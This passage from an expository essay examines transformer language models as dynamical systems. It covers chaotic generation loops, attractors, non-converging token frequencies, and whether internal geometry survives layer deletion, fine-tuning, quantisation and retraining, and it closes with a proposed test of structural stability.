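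The loop Jones studied can be chaotic in the strict sense, because its state, a blend of token embeddings, can vary continuously. A two-token version shows when the blend is sensitive to small differences. If p is the probability of the first token and T is the temperature, a small change in the logit gap changes p by p(1 − p)/T times as much. With a gap of 4, this factor is 0.018 at T = 1 and 0.0007 at T = 0.5, so the blend hardly responds. At a tie, it is 0.25 at T = 1 and 0.5 at T = 0.5. Lowering the temperature therefore makes the blend more stable when one token is clearly preferred, but more sensitive at a tie. In the full loop, the network's Jacobian also stretches or shrinks the difference.

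In a survey of models with 0.5 to 72 billion weights, Jones found chaotic behaviour without steering in the Qwen, OLMo and Llama families. Of 384 settings of the smallest Qwen model that had passed a short test for chaos, 319 still had no repeating orbit after 100,000 steps. The others began repeating after 600 to 97,500 steps, so some of the apparent chaos was temporary. Chaos also made the results hard to reproduce. When Jones changed only how the computer grouped its calculations, tiny rounding differences altered the text in 173 of 192 chaotic loops, but in only 7 of 192 periodic ones. Jones stresses that ordinary sampled generation is a different system.

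### How chaos can coexist with an attractor

A system can pull trajectories towards a set of states and still drive them apart within it. For example, a system could move points near a circular track. At every step, a point's distance from the track falls to a fifth of its previous value, while its position around the track, measured in laps from the starting line, doubles. A point that starts one metre off the track is less than a millimetre away after five steps. But two points that start on the track at 0.100 and 0.101 laps are about half a lap apart after nine steps.

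The whole track is an attractor, because every nearby point approaches and stays near it. We can predict that a point will be on the track but not where, unless we know its starting position very precisely. Attractors with chaotic motion often have a fractal shape, and mathematicians call attractors with this shape strange attractors.

Generated text could behave similarly. A disturbed run might return to grammatical text on the same topic, even though its exact words soon differ from those of the undisturbed run. Chaos would then count against the claim that generation settles into a few fixed texts, but not against the claim that it keeps returning to familiar kinds of text.

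However, staying within a limited region doesn't show that such a path attracts. Normalisation limits the size of the activations that each part of the network receives, whatever the model has learned. In Jones's loop, every state after the first step is a weighted average of token embeddings, so it can't leave the region they span.

### Text whose statistics never settle

Even if the words keep changing, their long-run frequencies might settle. Blumer, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Asymptotic Behavior of Transformers*, proved that this can fail in a transformer with one attention layer, no MLP and only three tokens. Attention weights all past tokens equally, so the model sees only the fraction of the text that each token makes up, P₁, P₂ and P₃. The probabilities of the next token are proportional to

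exp(−cP₂), exp(−cP₃), exp(−cP₁)

for tokens 1, 2 and 3 respectively, where c is a constant above 6. Each token therefore becomes rarer when the next one in the cycle is common, as in a game of rock, paper, scissors.

When c = 7 and the text so far is 40% token 1 and 30% each of tokens 2 and 3, the model produces token 3 only 20% of the time and tokens 1 and 2 40% of the time each. As token 3 becomes rare, token 2 becomes more common, which then suppresses token 1, and so on around the cycle. The frequencies could only settle where all three are equal, but that point is unstable, and with probability one the frequencies never converge.

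Each new token changes the frequencies less than the one before, so each turn takes longer than the last. Near the balance point with c = 7, the equations imply that the text becomes about 22 times as long with each turn. If one turn ended at 1,000 tokens, the next two would end at about 22,000 and 500,000. Someone who read a few thousand tokens could easily conclude that the frequencies had settled.

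The system still has an attractor, although the frequencies never settle at a point. Blumer and colleagues described the long-run changes with a smooth equation and found numerically that its solutions approach a repeating cycle.

They also proved a result in the other direction for a much broader class of transformers, which can have any number of layers and include MLPs and normalisation. For each such model, there is a temperature above which the long-run statistics of its stored keys and values converge to a single limit, whatever the prompt. But no one temperature works for all models, because multiplying a model's output vectors by 10 cancels the effect of raising the temperature tenfold. The theorem doesn't establish whether this temperature is low enough for a trained model to write sensible text. Such convergence would hardly be a sign of useful stable states, because the long-run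 statistics would be the same for a prompt about Harry Potter as for one about Star Wars.

### Pushing a text off its path

The hero stories that Benzon collected from ChatGPT would be a good test of whether generated text follows well-worn paths. A researcher could stop a story after the hero makes a plan, insert an unrelated paragraph about tax law, and let the model continue. If the hero then carried out the plan and the story ended in celebration, the story would have returned to its path after the disturbance, even if every sentence was new.

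The earlier part of the story would still be in the context, so the model could recover by reading it. A second version of the test should therefore delete all but the last few sentences before the inserted paragraph. If the five stages still returned, their return would come from the weights. If they returned only with the full text in place, the story's path would depend on what the model had already written, as repetition loops largely do.

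## Whether the geometry survives changes to the model itself

Most of the experiments so far changed the activations but not the model, so they bear on Lyapunov stability. To test Thom's structural stability, a researcher has to change the weights or the layers and check whether the same stable states remain in the same arrangement. Large changes certainly matter, since untrained models lack the sharp borders between stable regions and a copy of OLMo with random weights lacks most of the narrowing. Whether the arrangement survives small changes is still an open question.

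Steering is a borderline case. A single push changes only the activations, but adding the same vector at one layer, at every position and on every run, is equivalent to changing a constant in that layer's rule. Jones notes, for example, that steering along the output direction of one MLP neuron has the same effect as raising that neuron's activation by a constant amount at all positions. The folds in Jones's feedback loop are therefore changes to the system, even though no weight changed.

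### What would have to survive

When a system applies the same rule repeatedly, mathematicians can sometimes prove that its stable states persist if the rule changes slightly. *Stable non-minimal fixed points of threshold-linear networks* (2025) does this for a simple kind of recurrent network. The network's stable fixed points meet their conditions with some margin, so they survive any small enough change to the weights. The proof doesn't cover the layout of their basins, so it doesn't establish full structural stability.

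An ordinary transformer has a different rule at each layer, which makes the textbook definition too permissive. Let Fₗ and Gₗ be layer l of two models. To match them, we would need a change of coordinates hₗ at every layer such that

hₗ₊₁(Fₗ(x)) = Gₗ(hₗ(x))

If the layers of two models are reversible, we can always find coordinate changes hₗ that match each layer Fₗ of one model to the layer Gₗ of the other. We leave the input coordinates unchanged, and at each layer define hₗ₊₁ as undoing Fₗ, applying hₗ and then applying Gₗ. Any two reversible stacks of equal depth and width would then count as equivalent, even if one were trained and the other random. A researcher therefore has to specify which feature should survive a change to the model, such as the number of separate groups that a set of prompts forms.

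### Deleting and swapping layers

One crude way to change a model is to remove a whole layer. Residual connections make this easy because they carry the activation forward without that layer's update. Lad, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, removed each layer in turn from four GPT-2 and four Pythia models and, in separate tests, swapped pairs of neighbouring layers. Without retraining, the models generally kept 72–95% of their original top predictions. Removing a middle layer did the least harm, and swapping two neighbours did less harm than removing one layer.

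The first layer was an exception in every model, because deleting or swapping it spread the probability over many tokens. Swapping the last two layers had a similar effect in some models, though GPT-2's predictions stayed largely the same. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) had also found that only the first layer was crucial. Lad and colleagues suggest that this layer is an extension of the embedding table, so without it the later layers receive vectors unlike those they received in training.

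On the attractor account, later layers bring the altered activation back to its usual path, but simple addition can explain the results too. Two layers in sequence produce x + f(x) + g(x + f(x)). If the second update hardly depends on the first, this is roughly x + f(x) + g(x), and reversing the layers gives the same sum. Deleting a layer removes one of the terms, which would explain why deletion does more harm. Lad and colleagues credit the residual architecture, which lets many paths contribute to the same output.

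The top token is also a coarse measure, because many different final vectors produce the same one. Small chances of change compound as the model generates text. If each token independently had a 95% chance of staying the same, a run of 20 tokens would stay the same only 36% of the time.

*Dynamical Systems Analysis Reveals Functional Regimes in Large Language Models* (2026) altered a model less drastically, by adding noise to its weights or removing attention heads. The Hurst exponent, which measures how long fluctuations persist, stayed at about 0.72. A composite index of the model's dynamics fell to 0.19 with noise and 0.17 with the heads removed, but neither measure is a count of the model's stable states.

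### Fine-tuning

Fine-tuning continues the training of a finished model on a narrower task. To measure how far this changes the geometry, researchers often use centred kernel alignment (CKA). Let each row of H and H̃ be the two models' activations for the same text, with the average activation subtracted. Then

CKA = ‖H̃ᵀH‖² / (‖HᵀH‖ · ‖H̃ᵀH̃‖)

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The value is 1 if the two arrangements are identical. As *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) explains, rotating or uniformly rescaling the activations makes no difference, so a low value means that the relations between the points have changed.

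CKA can stay high through a qualitative change, though. Suppose prompts form two groups, at −1 and +1 along one direction, and vary independently along another with a variance of 9. Erasing the first direction merges the groups but lowers CKA only from 1 to 0.994. Unrelated networks can also score well above zero. *Language, Not Code Abstraction* (2026) reports a CKA of 0.674 between two untrained networks with different random weights.

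By this measure, fine-tuning mostly changes the later layers. *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (2026) found this in all four models it tested, on every task. *One Model to Translate Them All?* (2026) fine-tuned models for translation and found that the early layers stayed almost perfectly aligned with those of the original model. The final layer diverged where the model had to write in the target language.

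The training that turns a language model into an assistant changes some directions more than others. Du (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, compared models before and after this training and found that the direction for truthfulness stayed much the same and still worked for steering, while the direction for refusal changed. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) found that the training also changed the geometry within truthfulness, moving sycophantic lies, which tell users what they want to hear, away from other kinds of lie.

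Persistent homology describes the shape more directly. It links all points closer together than some distance, increases that distance, and records when separate clusters merge and when loops appear and fill in. In *Tracking Representation Dynamics in Large Language Models with Persistent Homology*, Malhotra, Ambadkar and colleagues (2026) applied it to the activations of 750 prompts while fine-tuning four models with 1 to 7 billion weights. The topology changed in an early burst and then settled. In Gemma-3-1B, for example, the loops changed fastest near step 20 with every seed and objective. The three models that started without instruction training refused about 2–3% of harmful requests throughout, so the change in shape had little visible effect on this behaviour.

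Malhotra and colleagues found that the topology changed less between later checkpoints. This is not yet evidence of structural stability, because the topology would also change less if the weights were changing less. Dividing the topological change by the size of the weight change would distinguish between these two explanations.

### Rounding the weights

Quantisation stores each weight with fewer bits, which makes a model cheaper to run. It suits this question because it changes almost every weight by a small, measurable amount. In *Perplexity Can Miss SAE Feature Damage Under Quantization*, Duan (2026) used a sparse autoencoder trained on the original model to read the activations of quantised versions. A feature "survived" if its activity in the original and quantised models had a correlation above 0.9 across the same tokens.

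| Bits per weight | Features surviving, Pythia-70M | Features surviving, Gemma-2-2B | Change in Gemma's perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 98.3% | 99.1% | +2.6% |
| 7 | 86.3% | 81.3% | −5.6% |
| 6 | 62.4% | 51.3% | +4.0% |
| 5 | 38.0% | 27.7% | +17.7% |
| 4 | 14.5% | 12.4% | +46.1% |

At 6 bits, nearly half of Gemma's features had dropped below the cutoff, but none had a correlation below 0.5. The decline is steepest between 7 and 5 bits, but more gradual than the collapse we would expect if a shared stable state disappeared. Features with high peak activity survived best, as they would if rounding only added noise that masked weak signals. With a fixed autoencoder, we also can't distinguish a lost feature from one that has only changed direction.

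*Cosine Similarity Is Not Evidence* (Varshney, 2026) measured how far the refusal direction in Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct turns when the weights are stored at lower precision. The refusal direction is the average activation on harmful prompts minus the average on harmless ones, so it varies with the choice of prompts. With 8-bit weights, which differed from the originals by 0.6% overall, the direction's cosine similarity to the original was 0.9999. With 4-bit weights, which differed by 10.7%, the similarity was 0.965, a turn of about 15°. A published similarity means little without a baseline for sampling noise. Within the 4-bit model, estimates from separate halves of the prompts had a cosine similarity of 0.980, so sampling noise doesn't explain the whole turn.

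Other measures barely change under quantisation. Singh and Sajjad (2025), in *Interpreting the Effects of Quantization on LLMs*, found no drastic change in neuron-level measures at 4 or 8 bits, and the number of inactive neurons stayed about the same. But in *Anosognosia in LLMs* (2026), a linear classifier could tell 16-, 8- and 4-bit versions apart almost perfectly from their activations, though not from their text. These findings are compatible. For example, if rounding added the same vector to every activation, a classifier would detect it easily, but the distances between prompts would not change.

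### Training again from another seed

Retraining from a different random seed is a much larger change than rounding. *The Butterfly Effect* (2025) found that altering a single weight early in training can send two otherwise identical runs to different solutions, while the same change later does not. But in training dynamics the weights are the state, so altering one changes the state of the system rather than the rule by which it evolves.

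*Polymorphism Is Rotation* (McCann, 2026) compared nine separately trained copies of Pythia-70M. An autoencoder trained on one copy's activations usually reconstructed another's less accurately than guessing the average would. After a single rotation of the activations, it explained 85–99% of their variance. A rotation preserves all distances, so copies that differed only by a rotation would have the same clusters and basins.

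A high score doesn't require the same detailed arrangement of activations. In a small test model, random points with the same mean and covariance as the real activations scored 94–98%. Individual features matched less well across the Pythia copies, with average correlations of 0.25–0.44 even after the rotation.

Whether seeds agree also depends on how the geometry is described. *Logic Before Language* (2026) found nearly the same pattern of similarity between layers across three seeds, with correlations above 0.99. But in *Context Staircase* (2026), small models trained on addition learned visibly different arrangements of the numbers when only the seed changed, because they picked up different frequencies. For example, the numbers 0 to 6 would appear in order around a circle at frequency one. At frequency two they would still lie on a circle, but in the order 0, 4, 1, 5, 2, 6, 3, so each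 number would have different neighbours.

The same issue arises in the debate over the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, a 2024 proposal that increasingly capable models converge on a shared representation. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) corrected similarity scores for model width and for the selection of the best-matching layers. After the correction, agreement about overall geometry largely disappeared, but the models still matched on which inputs are close neighbours. In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) consider the matter open because the correction, which takes a maximum over layers, can itself remove agreement about overall geometry.

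### The same shape from the same data

Even perfect agreement between models would not show that their dynamics are stable, since the agreement could come from the similar text they usually learn from. The circle of months appeared in word embeddings, which have no layers. *Convergent Evolution* (Fu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found strong patterns with periods of 2, 5 and 10 in how transformers, older recurrent networks and word embeddings represent numbers. The frequencies of numbers in the training text itself have the same periods.

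The data alone can account for the period-10 pattern in number embeddings, but training can add an arrangement that a later layer could easily use. Fu and colleagues trained a transformer and an LSTM, an older recurrent design, on the same data. A linear classifier could read a number's last digit from the transformer's embeddings with a score of 85, where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect. It did no better than chance on the LSTM's embeddings, although their period-10 pattern was stronger.

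### The embryology of a language model

*Embryology of a Language Model* (Wang, Baker and colleagues, 2025) cites Thom's 1972 book and treats training as the development of an embryo. The paper studies a two-layer transformer with 3 million weights and no MLPs. Its plots show tokens in context, as activation plots do, but each token's position depends on its 16 susceptibilities, one for each attention head.

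A susceptibility describes how a head's role responds to a small shift in the data. Up to constant factors, it approximates the rate at which a measure of the loss landscape around that head's weights changes as one continuation becomes slightly more common. In practice, Wang and colleagues estimate it by sampling small changes to the weights:

χ = −Cov(φ, ℓ − L)

Here φ is the rise in the overall loss L when only the head's weights change, and ℓ is the loss on the token in question. Suppose a head can change in only two ways, both equally likely. One does nothing, and the other raises the overall loss by 0.2 and the token's loss by 0.5. Then φ is 0 or 0.2, ℓ − L is 0 or 0.3, and χ is −0.015. A negative χ suggests that the head helps predict the token, and a positive χ suggests that it hinders that prediction.

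Wang and colleagues plotted the 16-dimensional points in a plane using UMAP, which is designed to keep near neighbours together. The points form a long, thin body that they call the "rainbow serpent", with tokens that the heads broadly promote at one end and tokens they broadly suppress at the other. Between training steps 9,000 and 17,500, the body thickened as the model developed its induction circuit, which continues repeated phrases such as "the cat … the cat". Spaces that follow other spaces also formed a "spacing fin", arranged roughly by how many spaces came before them.

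UMAP can distort distances across the whole plot and make uneven clouds look evenly dense. The thinness doesn't depend on UMAP, because a single direction accounted for 98.8% of the variance at step 900 and 95.2% at the end. The thickening also appears in the variance among repeated phrases, where the second direction's share rose from 2.3% to 6.4%. The fin is less certain. It separated from the body and later rejoined it, and the separation still appeared after a change in UMAP's settings, but persistent homology in all 16 dimensions would be a stronger check.

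Four models trained from different seeds produced plots with similar shapes and the same kinds of token in the same places, although different attention heads were responsible. The agreement is notable, but all four models shared an architecture, a tokenizer and a source of text. Repeated phrases and runs of spaces are properties of that text, so any model that learned to predict them might produce a similar plot.

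Wang and colleagues conjecture that the changes of shape correspond to changes in the geometry of the loss, much as Thom linked the stages of an embryo to catastrophes. They measured the susceptibilities, which depend on that geometry, but did not identify a singularity or show that a stable state disappeared. A sudden change in the loss is not enough to identify a catastrophe. *Memorisation and forgetting in a learning Hopfield neural network* (2025) explains why catastrophes are hard to identify in a learning network. A standard analysis looks for stable states with the parameters fixed, but during learning the parameters keep changing, and there are too many to map.

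### A test of structural stability

A looped model such as Huginn would be the best place to start, because it repeats one rule. A researcher would first choose a set of prompts, start each from many random states, and record how many stable states there are and which starts lead to each. The researcher would then change the weights in a chosen direction by gradually larger amounts, measured relative to their original size, and check whether this record still holds. Varshney's figures of 0.6% for 8-bit rounding and 10.7% for 4-bit rounding give a sense of scale.

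A researcher can use the model's derivatives to find the threshold. A fixed point persists as long as no eigenvalue of its Jacobian reaches 1, so the researcher can track the fixed point through small weight changes and forecast where it will vanish. Tracking matters because a forecast from the starting point alone can be far off. In the ball example, the derivative of one jump at the left well is 0.8 at b = 0 and initially rises by 0.3 per unit of b. At that rate, the derivative would reach 1 and the well would vanish at b = 0.67. The well actually vanishes at b = 0.385, because the derivative rises faster as the well gets shallower.

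In an ordinary model, the description could be the groups that prompts form at a middle layer. If the closest members of two groups are a distance g apart, the groups can't touch until at least one activation has moved by at least g/2. A researcher can estimate how large a weight change that takes from the derivative of the activations with respect to the weights. Groups can exist without attraction, so the researcher should also repeat the paraphrase test on the altered model to check whether later layers still bring pushed activations back.

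Adding random noise to the weights would be too easy a test, because structural stability has to hold for every sufficiently small change. A random direction among billions of weights will probably miss the most damaging changes, so the researcher should also search for the change of a given size that brings two groups, or a stable state and its border, closest together.

Jones has come nearest to such a test by forecasting how long the feedback loop would linger near a vanished orbit. Six forecasts missed, all at one fold, and they were only 3–5% too short. But Jones varied steering and temperature, and no one has yet made the equivalent forecast for a change to trained weights. Such a forecast would support Thom's picture if the chosen description stayed the same up to the predicted threshold and then changed in the predicted way. A gradual decline like the one in Duan's features would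 not support it, nor would a result that a copy with random weights could match.
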